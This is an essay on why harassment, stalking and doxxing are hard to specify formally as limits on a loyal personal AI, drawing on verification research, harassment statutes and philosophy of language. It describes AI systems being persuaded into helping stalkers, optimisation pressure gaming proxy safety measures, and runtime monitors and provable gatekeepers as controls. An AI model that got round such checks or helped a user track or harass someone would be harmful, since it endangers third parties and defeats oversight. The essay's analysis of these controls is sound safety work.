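# Why harassment, stalking and intrusions on privacy resist formal specification

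## A loyal personal AI with provable limits on harm to others

A personal AI is an assistant that acts for one person. It reads that person's mail, searches the web, makes calls and writes messages in their name, and it is useful because it serves their interests. Formal verification is a much older branch of computer science in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a written requirement on every possible input, instead of testing only some inputs. Since about 2023, a group of AI researchers has argued for holding powerful AI systems to that standard. For personal AIs, some requirements would have to protect people other than the user, including people the user wants to harass, expose or follow. These requirements are hard to write, mostly because of the nature of these harms rather than the mathematics of proof.

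### One property that can be proved

Take a laptop with an AI agent on it, and the requirement that no file leaves the device without a password. The laptop keeps a time-ordered record of the agent's actions and observations: the user enters the correct password at 9:00, the agent opens a file at 9:01, the agent uploads it at 9:02. Such a record is a *trace*. A *predicate* is a condition that is true or false of an event in the trace. The requirement needs two of them: Sent (this event puts a file on the network) and PasswordOK (this event is the entry of the correct password). The whole requirement then fits on one line:

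for every trace e₁, …, eₙ and every i: if Sent(eᵢ), then PasswordOK(eⱼ) for some j < i.

That line is a *safety specification*, a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects of an AI system are acceptable. To prove that the system meets it, an engineer also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would describe the operating system, listing every instruction that can put a file on the network. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks or proves that the system meets the specification under the world model. In this case it shows that no possible run of the software uploads a file before a password is entered. But if the laptop has a Bluetooth radio that the world model leaves out, a file can leave by Bluetooth even though the proof is valid.

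A *runtime monitor* provides the same guarantee with less work. It is a program that checks each proposed action against a rule over the trace and can block it. For the password rule, the monitor has to store only whether anyone has entered the password yet. An engineer can prove the property of this small program without analyzing the agent, however large and opaque the agent is.

This works because a computer can evaluate both predicates without human judgment. But PasswordOK is a proxy for the owner's agreement to the transfer. A thief who has learned the password satisfies the specification, and so does a woman who types it under pressure from her husband.

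### The case for proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the boldest case for the programme. They argue that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it, and that an adversary will look for whatever remains. Mathematical proof avoids this problem because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof can be very hard, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is quick. The checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People can therefore let an AI they do not trust write the proof, as long as they trust the checker.

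Tegmark and Omohundro build an architecture on this. A provably compliant system is any hardware, software or social system that provably meets formal specifications. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998, is software that comes with a proof that it complies. Secure chips would run only this kind of code, and "provable contracts" in the hardware of drones, laboratories and data centres would check a proof before allowing a physical action. This design would prevent misuse as well as accidents, because no user could persuade a system to do what it provably cannot do. A stalker can win a chatbot's help with a sad story, so limits that persuasion cannot change have an obvious appeal for anyone worried about stalking.

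Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only formal proof can make AI safe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some way of violating it exists, and a capable adversary may find it. This argument assumes that somebody has already stated the safety property. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering algorithms, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and proving that it does. They leave the specification to humans, with AI assistance, and in 2023 they named the code and the proof as the "two really hard steps". That ranking fits their examples, such as a rule against access without valid credentials, which is, as they say, quite easy to write. They leave harder requirements, such as not driving humanity extinct, for later.

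For harassment, writing a precise definition is probably harder than finding the proof. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs, but the definition of harassment has not improved comparably. In *Regulating AGI*, a later essay, Omohundro describes a provable contract as a gatekeeper that executes an action if and only if the accompanying proof passes a check, and he claims that such contracts can implement "any constraint that can be precisely stated". The claim is plausible, but it covers harassment only if a constraint against harassment can be precisely stated.

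### Guaranteed Safe AI and its levels of specification

In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro published a more careful version with fifteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one whose world model, safety specification and verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and overestimate them where it cannot be exact. The guarantee may be an outright proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges as the verifier gets more computing time.

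In their formal definition, a policy is a function from the past sequence of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The formalism can therefore express rules about history, since the policy takes the whole past sequence as input, and rules about risk, such as a ceiling of one in a million on the probability of some bad outcome.

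Dalrymple and colleagues then rank specifications by how much safety each kind would give *if it succeeded*. The right-hand column below applies their levels to a personal AI.

| Level | Kind of specification | A personal AI at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Only the user's wishes count |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system by intuition and preference | A panel reads sample conversations and marks the bad ones |
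| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | House rules that include "do not help the user harass anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited, tractable properties | The password rule |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components that tie human concepts to physical states | "Send no message that the classifier marks as a threat" |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI composes and humans audit | An AI drafts a definition of unwanted contact, and people check every piece |
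| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, at great effort | A full definition of harassment in logic |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Harassment, courtship, journalism, debt collection and the rest |

The ranking doesn't show how feasible each level is, or imply that engineers are steadily moving up it. Levels 3 and 4 are of most practical interest for protecting other people. Level 3 is solid but narrow. Level 4 covers more by using *learned predicates*, whose truth a trained classifier determines, but how much a proof is then worth is a separate problem.

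Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on diverse facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way of reading beliefs out of a black box. They also call "harm" a vague predicate, because in some cases people disagree about whether anyone was harmed at all. An appendix sketches a causal definition of harm, which they call just a starting point.

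The specification "for every trace and every i: not Harass(eᵢ)" is shorter and logically simpler than the laptop's password rule, but the verifier cannot start checking it because no procedure decides Harass.

They consider several ways around such a predicate. Engineers can substitute a proxy that is easier to measure, but proxies tend to fail when a system optimises for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary life may stop tracking it once a capable system searches for actions that pass the measure, and a hostile user has a motive to direct that search. Engineers can also specify safety for a whole system when they cannot specify it for a part. For example, nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian, but engineers can still formalise safety for the whole car because a collision is a physical event. Harassment has no obvious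 equivalent event on which to base a specification.

The world model also has to include people, who are difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and verifying the specification against all of them. This is sensible for a robot that must not hit anyone, however people move. But the same method would forbid every letter, because fear is always a possible reaction.

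Their general reply is that nearly every approach to AI safety shares this problem, since it needs some formal target, and that better AI will help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates differ. Both points seem right, but when two definitions of harassment differ on a case, someone still has to decide which one got it right.

### What the authors have published since

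Dalrymple took the idea to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable gatekeepers. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said the plan had changed because frontier AI was advancing so fast that broadening the programme's toolkit had become more worthwhile than building specialised AI systems to use it. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, now lists him as a technical advisor. Nora Ammann directs the programme, and in its revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she reports that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from machine-learning work to tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

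Two passages in the thesis bear on third parties. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must audit those. She also asks how specifications that settle acceptable risks and trade-offs between competing preferences can be legitimate to the people they affect. The thesis lists dozens of possible applications, from cryptographic libraries to wastewater plants, but none concerns one person's conduct towards another. That is a reasonable choice for a programme that ends in 2027, but it leaves the problem of specifying harms such as harassment and stalking roughly as it was in 2024.

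### Why loyalty calls for limits

An assistant that serves its user well will also serve a spiteful user well. A human secretary whose employer wants his ex-wife's new address may ask why, and a private detective may risk losing his licence. Tegmark and Omohundro make the general point that moral emotions and the legal system restrain people but need not restrain an AGI. A perfectly loyal AI raises no such obstacles and has unlimited patience. The target is a *third party*, someone other than the user whom a personal AI affects. She did not choose the product or accept its terms, and she cannot switch it off.

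A personal AI can stay loyal by taking its goals from its user while accepting limits on the means it uses. If it cared about everybody equally instead, it would no longer be on its user's side. Philosophers call a limit that an agent may not cross, however much it would gain, a side constraint. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes such constraints for every AI system. Negative rights protect a person from interference, whereas positive rights entitle a person to something, such as schooling. Bajgar and Horenovsky see no reason why all AI systems should have to provide pensions, but all of them can refrain from violating people's rights while pursuing their owners' aims. They also expect that governments which disagree about values in general could agree on a short list of protections. Another reason to apply the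 constraints to all systems is that a man whose assistant refuses to track a woman will use one that doesn't refuse.

The mechanism they propose is softer than the word "constraint" suggests. The AI estimates the risk that a plan violates a right. Plans above a threshold are off the table, and plans below it incur a penalty in proportion to the risk. If R is the most the AI could earn from its main task, they set the penalty for a violation at R/p. With p at one in a thousand, the penalty is a thousand times R, and any plan with a larger chance of violation loses more in expectation than it could gain. (They describe p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the arithmetic works only if p is the tolerated chance of a violation.)

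It is harder to decide which rights can play this part. Bajgar and Horenovsky would begin with widely accepted ones, such as the rights to life and property. The ban on torture is absolute, but most rights are principles that courts weigh against one another. They give the example of privacy and free speech, where nobody can say in advance which will prevail. Disputes about harassment and exposure often take this form. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define a behaviour as respecting human rights if a particular system of adjudication would judge that it does. In a specification, that would be a *subjective predicate*, one that a formal rule names but leaves to human judgement. They hope that AI systems will learn to predict that judgement.

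Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest writing a "conservative" formal rule, one that is sufficient for respecting a right without capturing what the right means. For example, a robot that always keeps a minimum distance from people will not hit them. A personal AI could similarly be barred from writing to anyone who has not already written to its user. This rule is easy to prove and would protect many strangers from unwanted messages. But it would also block job applications and letters of condolence, and it would not protect a woman who once answered her harasser, because the AI could then keep writing to her.

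### Three requests

Suppose a man instructs his AI to find the current address of a woman he names, write to her every week, and tell him when she is at home. Each instruction has innocent and harmful versions.

| Request | Innocent version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Find her current address | They grew up on the same street, and he is sending invitations to a reunion | She moved last year to get away from him |
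| Write to her every week | She is his aunt, she is recovering from a stroke, and she likes getting letters | She has asked him to stop, and each letter tells her that he has not |
| Tell him when she is at home | He brings her shopping, and she has shared her calendar so that he does not find the house empty | He means to be waiting when she opens the door |

In the harmful versions, she is the *target*, the third party the harassment, exposure or tracking is aimed at. Fulfilling one request can also help with another. Her address is a *contact channel*, a route by which the AI can reach her, and he can also use it to watch her home.

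An engineer who treated this like the laptop case would start with predicates, and several are easy to write: the AI returned an address, the AI sent the woman a message, the AI reported that she was in. A device can log these events as reliably as it logs an upload, but the log may look the same in both columns of the table. If the woman wrote back to say stop, the trace includes her message too. It may not include her reason for moving, his reason for asking, or what a friendly-looking letter from him means to her.

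## How the law defines harassment, stalking and doxxing

Statutes are the obvious place to look for a definition that an engineer could copy into a specification, because legislators have been defining these harms for decades and defence lawyers have challenged the wording in court. A computer could evaluate some parts of the statutes, but those parts rarely decide a case.

### The British Act

Parliament passed the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* after several high-profile stalking cases showed that existing law was inadequate. Oxford University Press's *Protection from harassment or stalking* (2016), a textbook chapter, calls the Act "widely drawn". Section 1, which applies in England and Wales, forbids a person to pursue a *course of conduct* that he knows or ought to know amounts to harassment of another person. A course of conduct is a series of acts that a court judges together,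 each of which may be lawful alone. A person ought to know if "a reasonable person in possession of the same information" would think the conduct amounted to harassment. He has a defence if he was preventing or detecting crime, acting under legal authority or requirement, or acting reasonably in the particular circumstances.

In the notation of the password rule, for a course of conduct c aimed at one person:

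Offence(c) if Occasions(c) ≥ 2 and Harassment(c) and (Knows(c) or OughtToKnow(c)) and not Excused(c).

Harassment is again the hardest predicate here. Under section 7 of the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*, references to harassing a person "include" alarming her or causing her distress. This doesn't define harassment, because plenty of distressing conduct isn't harassment, such as sending two letters about an unpaid bill. Courts also require the conduct to be "oppressive and unacceptable", a test that Personnel Today reports for employers, but a program can't evaluate those words either.

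The reasonable-person test doesn't define harassment either. It disregards the defendant's own opinion of his behaviour, so a man who sends forty letters and thinks they are charming can still be guilty. But the reasonable person has to decide whether the conduct "amounted to harassment", which is the undefined term. Jurors and magistrates can apply the test because they already know roughly what harassment is, whereas a program given only the statute would keep returning to the same undefined term.

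The phrase "the same information" is also hard to apply to a personal AI, because the user may know things the assistant doesn't. A man may know that a woman moved to get away from him and not tell his assistant. If an engineer applies the test to what the assistant knows, the man can pass it by saying very little, but the assistant can't apply the test to information it doesn't have.

Even counting incidents takes some judgement. The Act requires at least two occasions for a single target. Parliament later added an offence for campaigns against several people. It requires only one occasion for each of them if the aim is to persuade someone to do something he need not do, or to give up something he is entitled to do. In *Lau v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the court said that incidents are less likely to amount to harassment the fewer they are and the further apart they occur,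 though a threat repeated every year on someone's birthday might. Temporal logic can express counts and intervals, but someone has to choose the numbers that define harassment.

Since 2012 England and Wales have also had two stalking offences. The prosecution must show harassment and that the acts involved are associated with stalking, such as following someone, watching them or monitoring their internet use. Parliament left this list open, and *Stalking protection orders on conviction*, a provision of 2026, calls the listed acts "examples".

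In *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (November 2026), the Home Office announced a single standalone stalking offence to replace the current two, because stalking is harder to prosecute when the victim shows no fear or doesn't know that anyone is following her. The new offence would focus on the stalker's behaviour, and ministers are considering a reasonable-person test of its likely impact. LBC's *'Hideous crime' of stalking to be made standalone offence* reports that victims would no longer need to demonstrate fear or distress, but *Переслідування стане одним злочином замість двох* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, cites the BBC as saying that ministers promised only to consider this change. The government has given no date for the legislation, so the 1997 Act, as amended, still applies.

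### American law and the speaker's state of mind

The US federal stalking statute, *18 U.S.C. § 2261A. Stalking*, requires that the defendant intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance with one of those aims. The conduct must also either place the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or be conduct that "causes, attempts to cause, or would be reasonably expected to cause" substantial emotional distress. Of these three tests for distress, a runtime monitor can use only the last two, because it has to decide before the message is sent and anyone has reacted to it. The second test depends on what the user is trying to do, and the third on what a reasonable person would expect.

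Many states have their own stalking laws, and Colorado's led to the Supreme Court's main decision on what a speaker must have understood. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the defendant had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a singer he had never met. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened a new account. Some messages were banal, such as an offer to pick something up for her at the store. Others suggested that he was watching her, and a few told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado charged him with repeatedly communicating in a way that would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress and did cause it. The trial court found that a reasonable person would have viewed the messages as threatening. Under that standard, the state did not have to prove what Counterman himself understood.

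The Supreme Court held that this violated the First Amendment. It accepted that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person receiving it. To punish the speaker, however, the state must also prove something about his mind, and the Court went through the options:

- purpose, where he wants his words to be received as threats
- knowledge, where he is practically certain that they will be
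- recklessness, where he consciously disregards a substantial risk that they will be
- negligence, where he is unaware of the risk but should have noticed it

The majority chose recklessness and ruled out negligence, which is roughly what "ought to know" means in the British Act. A man who sincerely believes that a stranger enjoys his messages can therefore be guilty under that Act but not in the United States, if the case there rests on threats. So an engineer can't use one legal definition of harassment for users in every country.

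The decision also leaves partly open how the law treats persistent contact that isn't threatening. According to Popehat's *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception*, seven justices required some culpable state of mind, but only five held that recklessness is enough for threats in general. Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch accepted recklessness for this case because the contact was repeated and unwelcome. Sotomayor wrote that a stalking prosecution of this kind didn't need to rely on the law of threats.

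### Tracking and doxxing laws

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women (Directive 2024/1385) sets minimum offences that member states must have in national law by June 2027. Article 6 defines cyber stalking as repeatedly or continuously using technology to track or monitor a person's movements and activities, without their consent or legal authorisation, where this is likely to cause them serious harm. The conduct must be intentional, but the offence doesn't require proof that the person noticed it. Cyber harassment, under Article 7, includes repeated threats, joining others in publicly abusing one person, and some forms of *doxxing*. Doxxing is publishing or passing on a person's identifying or locating details without consent, in a way that exposes them to harm, but the directive covers only material made public in order to incite others to cause physical or serious psychological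 harm.

Illinois and Australia have laws specifically against doxxing. The Illinois Civil Liability for Doxing Act, in force since January 2024, lets a victim sue someone who intentionally published her identifying information without consent. She must show that he intended it to be used to harm or harass her, that he knew or recklessly disregarded that she was likely to suffer death, injury or stalking, and that she suffered real consequences, such as mental anguish or having to move house. In December 2024, Australia made it a federal crime to use a phone or internet service to distribute someone's personal data in a way that reasonable people would regard as menacing or harassing in all the circumstances. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the offender targets people because of a characteristic such as race or religion.

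Australia's doxxing offence defines personal data as information that identifies a person or allows someone to contact or locate her, and lists examples including names, telephone numbers and home addresses. Software can find most of these in a block of text, so an engineer can copy this part of the offence more or less directly. But the definition also covers the entries in a telephone directory, and a court must decide whether the conduct was "menacing or harassing", which is what makes it wrongful.

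### Which elements a machine could decide

The table below sorts the recurring elements by what it would take to evaluate them. A "log" here means the assistant's own trace.

| Element | How the laws treat it | What could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of acts | Two occasions for a single target in the UK; "repeatedly" in Colorado; a single publication can be enough for doxxing | A log, for acts that go through the assistant. A log plus outside facts if the user also acts by hand or through other accounts |
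| Target's distress or fear | Colorado requires actual distress; the EU directive requires only likely harm | A log plus outside facts once it has happened, such as her testimony. Only judgement beforehand |
| Reasonable-person test | Central in the UK, Colorado and Australia | Only judgement |
| Intent or recklessness | Intent in US federal law and Illinois; recklessness for threats after *Counterman*; "ought to know" is enough in the UK | Only judgement, though a log can supply evidence |
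| Lack of consent | Express in the EU tracking offence and in Illinois; usually implicit elsewhere | A log, if she has told him to stop. Otherwise a log plus outside facts, and judgement where someone may have pressured her into agreeing |
| Exceptions for legitimate purposes | Crime prevention, legal authority and reasonable conduct in the UK | A log plus outside facts for legal authority. Only judgement for the rest |

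The log records the number of acts better than any other element, but that number is the least useful for telling stalking from ordinary contact, since an affectionate nephew can send more letters than most stalkers. Consent is more promising because people often give or refuse it in a form that a device can record, such as a shared calendar, a block or a message saying stop.

### Rules and standards

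Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, fixes in advance which facts matter. A standard, such as a ban on careless driving, names a quality and leaves someone to decide later whether the conduct had it. The password requirement is a rule, while the reasonable-person test is a standard and would be a subjective predicate in a specification.

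Legislatures mostly chose standards for harassment because a fixed list covers both too much and too little. People with bad intentions can look for what it leaves out. According to the amendment notes on GovInfo, the US federal offence required the stalker to travel across a state line or within federal territory until 2000, so it did not cover a man who stayed at home and sent messages. Congress revised the text that year, in 2006 to add surveillance, and again in 2013. Stalkers can change methods faster than Congress made these revisions. In *My stalker has been held to account*, the Crown Prosecution Service describes a man who hacked someone else's account to keep watching his former partner after she blocked him on social media, and who created fake dating profiles in her name. A list of forbidden acts drafted in 1997 would not have included fake dating profiles.

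A list of banned acts long enough to stop Counterman would also stop many other people. A rule against writing again to someone who has not replied would cover him, but also a tenant writing to a landlord about a broken boiler. The British exception for reasonable conduct protects people like the tenant, and nobody could list them all in advance.

The main argument against vague standards is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to tell what the law forbids before they act, rather than find out from a verdict. Vague standards also give police and prosecutors too much discretion. In *Harassment Act 1997*, a criminal defence barrister complains that the British Act has become a weapon in petty neighbourhood disputes, where whoever complained "longest and loudest" often gets the other party prosecuted. An official investigation of the police response, which Police Law Blog summarises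 in *Stalking, a review*, found the criminal law on stalking unclear and difficult to apply. An earlier check of police work had found that three in twenty stalking cases were wrongly recorded as other offences, according to Закон і Бізнес.

In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court took seriously a version of this worry, that speakers who can't tell which statements are illegal will also avoid lawful ones. The Court didn't change which statements are prohibited, but it required proof of a guilty mind so that an honest mistake about what is prohibited isn't a crime. This works well enough for courts, which have always had to infer what defendants were thinking. An engineer who copied this approach would add the speaker's state of mind, which a machine can't decide, to a rule that already contains one predicate a machine can't decide.

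Fair notice probably matters less for an assistant than for a criminal law, because an assistant that declines to send a letter imprisons nobody and can explain the refusal before anything has happened. The chilling effect remains, though. A monitor that blocks anything near a vague line would impose the caution the Court feared on every user at once, without a jury to correct it.

Standards are workable in court because a person applies them, with evidence, after the event, to relatively few cases. A personal AI would have to apply them to every message it sends. In England and Wales, prosecutors brought 7,168 stalking cases in 2024–25, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, while the Home Office estimates that around 1.9 million people experienced stalking in the year to March 2026.

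### The three requests under these laws

Suppose the man from the earlier example lives in England and asks his assistant for the woman's address, a weekly letter to her, and updates on when she is at home.

The letters are the easiest case. The count reaches two in the second week, both for the recovering aunt and for the woman who wants him gone. If the woman wrote back telling him to stop, her message is good evidence that the contact is unwelcome and that he ought to know it. A cautious engineer could block further letters on those facts alone. This would occasionally be wrong, since the sender may need to serve her with court papers, but he could document that he falls under the exception for legal authority. If she never answered, as Counterman's target never did, only the reasonable-person test remains.

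Finding her address once is a single act, so it isn't a course of conduct by itself, but it becomes part of one if he goes on to use the address. The doxxing laws don't fit this case well, because their drafters had in mind someone who exposes an address to other people, and here the assistant tells only its own user.

Reporting when she is at home comes closest to the EU offence of cyber stalking, which is repeated monitoring by technology without consent. The assistant can check whether she has shared her calendar with him for this purpose. In England, covert monitoring falls into a gap in the law that the Home Office wants to close, because a woman who doesn't know that he is watching her feels no fear yet. A specification that prohibited monitoring only once it distressed her would permit it for as long as it stayed secret.

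Courts can turn the standard into a rule for one particular person. A stalking protection order can impose whatever prohibitions the court thinks necessary to protect someone else from that person, such as a ban on contacting her or going near her street. Once the judge has decided what to prohibit, the question is mostly whether the person did it. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the court decides on the balance of probability, no conviction is needed, and breach carries up to five years in prison. Since 26 November 2026 courts have also been able to make these orders themselves at the end of a criminal case, even after an acquittal.

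In *Government missed "crucial opportunity" on stalking review* (2026), Claire Waxman, the Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales, objects to the government's plan to treat contact after a conviction mainly as breach of an order. She argues that, to the victim, one new message continues the same pattern of abuse, and that a conviction should not work as a "reset button". A monitor that checked only for breaches of the order would also miss this pattern.

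For an assistant, though, a court order is about the most useful thing the law can provide. If a court has told the man not to contact this woman or look for her, the assistant can refuse all three requests without judging his character. To do so, it needs the text of the order and a reliable way to confirm that she is the person named in it. But a woman who moved away quietly, hoping he wouldn't notice, may never have asked for an order.

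## Why the words of a message do not settle whether it is harassment

A woman gets a text message: "I saw you at the park today." If a friend sent it, she may reply that he should have come over to say hello, but if it came from a man she has a restraining order against, she may call the police. The wording is the same in both cases, so a program that reads only the text can't tell them apart.

Suppose a friend and a stalker send the same sentence, and only the stalker's message is harassment. Any function that sees only the text and returns "harassment" or "not harassment" must give both messages the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. This is true whether the function is a list of banned words, a neural network or a panel of experts. More training data doesn't help. If one in a thousand people who send the sentence is stalking the recipient, the most accurate label is "not harassment",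 which is right 99.9 per cent of the time but misses every stalker. A classifier could return a probability instead, but both messages would get the same probability, so any threshold would block both or neither.

### What context adds

A function that classifies messages as harassment could take more inputs than the words, starting with the relationship between sender and recipient. A restraining order that bans contact settles the question, because the ban covers even "happy birthday". Without an order, knowing that the sender is the recipient's former husband helps less, because he may be trying to frighten her or may be about to mention the coat that their daughter left on a swing.

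History can settle some of these cases. If she told him that morning that she would be walking the dog there, he is making small talk. But if she moved to the town six months ago and told nobody from her old life, she learns from his message that he has found her. The relevant history therefore includes what she believes he could know, as well as what they have said to each other.

The audience matters even when the sender is harmless. If a friend posts the sentence under her photograph on a public page instead of sending it privately, any hostile stranger who reads the page learns which park she uses.

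In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker performs. The *locutionary* act is uttering words with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as greeting, warning or promising. The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about by uttering them, such as reassuring or frightening someone. The friend and the stalker perform the same locutionary act, but the friend greets her and the stalker intimidates her. Since a threat is something a speaker does in speaking and distress is an effect, harassment laws are mostly about the illocutionary and perlocutionary acts, while an assistant's log mainly records the locutionary act.

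An assistant will never have some of these inputs, especially the user's real purpose, because the user can lie about it. But even an assistant that had every fact would still have a problem.

### Disagreement that more facts cannot resolve

The word "harassment" is vague in the ordinary sense that it has no sharp boundary. Suppose a mother has asked her adult son to stop contacting her, and every Christmas he still sends a card that reads "thinking of you". People who agree about what he sent, why he sent it and how she felt when it arrived may still disagree about whether he is harassing her, because they disagree about how much persistence a family tie excuses.

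The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a further difficulty in his essay *Verifiability* (1945). A word's use can be clear in every case so far and still be unsettled in a case that nobody foresaw. He imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. The existing rules for the word "gold" don't settle whether it applies, because nobody wrote them with such a substance in mind. Waismann called this *open texture*. He thought that more exact rules could cure vagueness, but that people could never close every gap left by open texture in advance.

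H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but a judge could know everything about a child's electric toy car and still not know whether the rule covers it. Hart attributes this to the rule makers' unsettled aims as well as their limited foresight. They wanted a quiet park but had never decided how much quiet to give up for children's games, so the judge has to make that choice for them.

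Harassment has open texture too. Suppose a man trains a chatbot on his former girlfriend's old messages and talks to it every night. He never contacts her, but a mutual friend tells her about it and she is horrified. Parliament can't have considered such a case when it passed the Protection from Harassment Act in 1997.

Missing context, vagueness and open texture each need a different remedy from an engineer. More data can supply missing context. A stipulation can remove vagueness, for instance by allowing one card a year after a request to stop, but the precise rule is then wrong for some families. Open texture requires someone with the authority to decide new cases and amend the specification, and any proof from before an amendment covers only the old version.

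### How often context changes people's judgements

Researchers have tested how often context changes people's judgements by asking them to label comments as toxic or abusive with and without the surrounding conversation. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) summarises two early experiments. In 2020, Pavlopoulos and colleagues took 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, and showed annotators each comment either alone or with the title and the previous comment. The context changed 5 per cent of the labels, or about a dozen, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. In 2021, Menini and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 8,000 tweets. When annotators could see all the earlier messages in the thread, the share of tweets they marked as abusive fell from 18 to 10 per cent.

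These results point in opposite directions, and later work suggests the direction depends partly on whom a post is about. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), context moved labels towards toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and towards non-toxic for posts about the other groups in the study. So an engineer can't make up for missing context by making a text-only classifier uniformly stricter or more lenient.

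The 5 per cent figure probably understates the problem for a personal AI. All of these experiments add conversation. They don't tell the annotator that the sender is the recipient's former husband, or that she moved house to avoid him. They also ask about toxicity or abuse, which is a different question from harassment. A typical wording appears in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), where Claude models rate comments with and without the comment they reply to. The prompt describes a very toxic comment as hateful, aggressive or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The sentence about the park is none of these things, even from a stalker. (The labels there also come from a model, so any change in them reflects the model's use of context and not necessarily a person's.)

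A classifier that is given the context may not use it well. When Menini and colleagues attached the relevant earlier posts to each tweet, their classifier got worse, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025). A later design that encodes the context separately generally did better than joining the texts, so better engineering can solve part of the problem.

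*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) objects that even when a classifier computes y = f(x, C) from a text x and its context C, its designers usually treat y as a fixed property of the text that the context helps to recover. The paper proposes to define toxicity by the norms that an audience sees someone break and the stress that follows. It is right that the label belongs to the whole event. But stress, like the distress that some stalking laws require, comes too late for a monitor to use and is absent when victims don't know they are being watched.

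### Defining harm by cause and effect

A specification might avoid the wording problem by using what happens to the target as its test, instead of the words. The causal definition of harm in the appendix to the Guaranteed Safe AI paper takes this approach. It comes from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Halpern co-wrote both papers.

The definition starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One variable is the outcome for a particular person, and each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1. The model also contains a *default utility* d, the level against which the outcome counts as good or bad. An action x that leads to outcome o harms her if both of these hold:

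- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: there is an alternative action x′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

A further condition, H3, marks out *strict* harm: the alternative would not really have left her worse off than she is.

Beckers and colleagues use a careful test of causation. The simplest test asks whether the outcome would have been different without the action, and it fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose an assistant gives a man a woman's address. If it had refused, he would have bought the address from a people-search service, a business that sells compiled addresses and phone numbers. He would have found her either way, so by the simple test the assistant's answer was not a cause. The careful test allows the modeller to hold other variables at their actual values, including the fact that the service did not supply the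 address. If the modeller holds that fixed and removes the assistant's answer, the man doesn't find her, so the answer was a cause.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention in their appendix that the full definition of causation is more complicated, but they use the simple test. An engineer who copied this test would excuse the assistant whenever someone else would have helped.

The definition works well when a man twists a woman's arm until it breaks. She is worse off than the obvious default of being uninjured, and he could have left her alone. But even with a broken arm, the answer can depend on how someone sets up the model. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river by the arm and breaks it. Drowning has a utility of 0, rescue with a broken arm 0.8, and rescue unhurt 1. If the model contains only the choice between this rescue and no rescue, H2 fails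 because the only alternative is worse, so Veronica did no harm. If the model also includes a gentler rescue, H2 holds, and Veronica harmed Betty if the default d is 1 but not if it is 0. Beckers and colleagues find the lower default quite defensible, since Betty presumably cared only about getting out alive.

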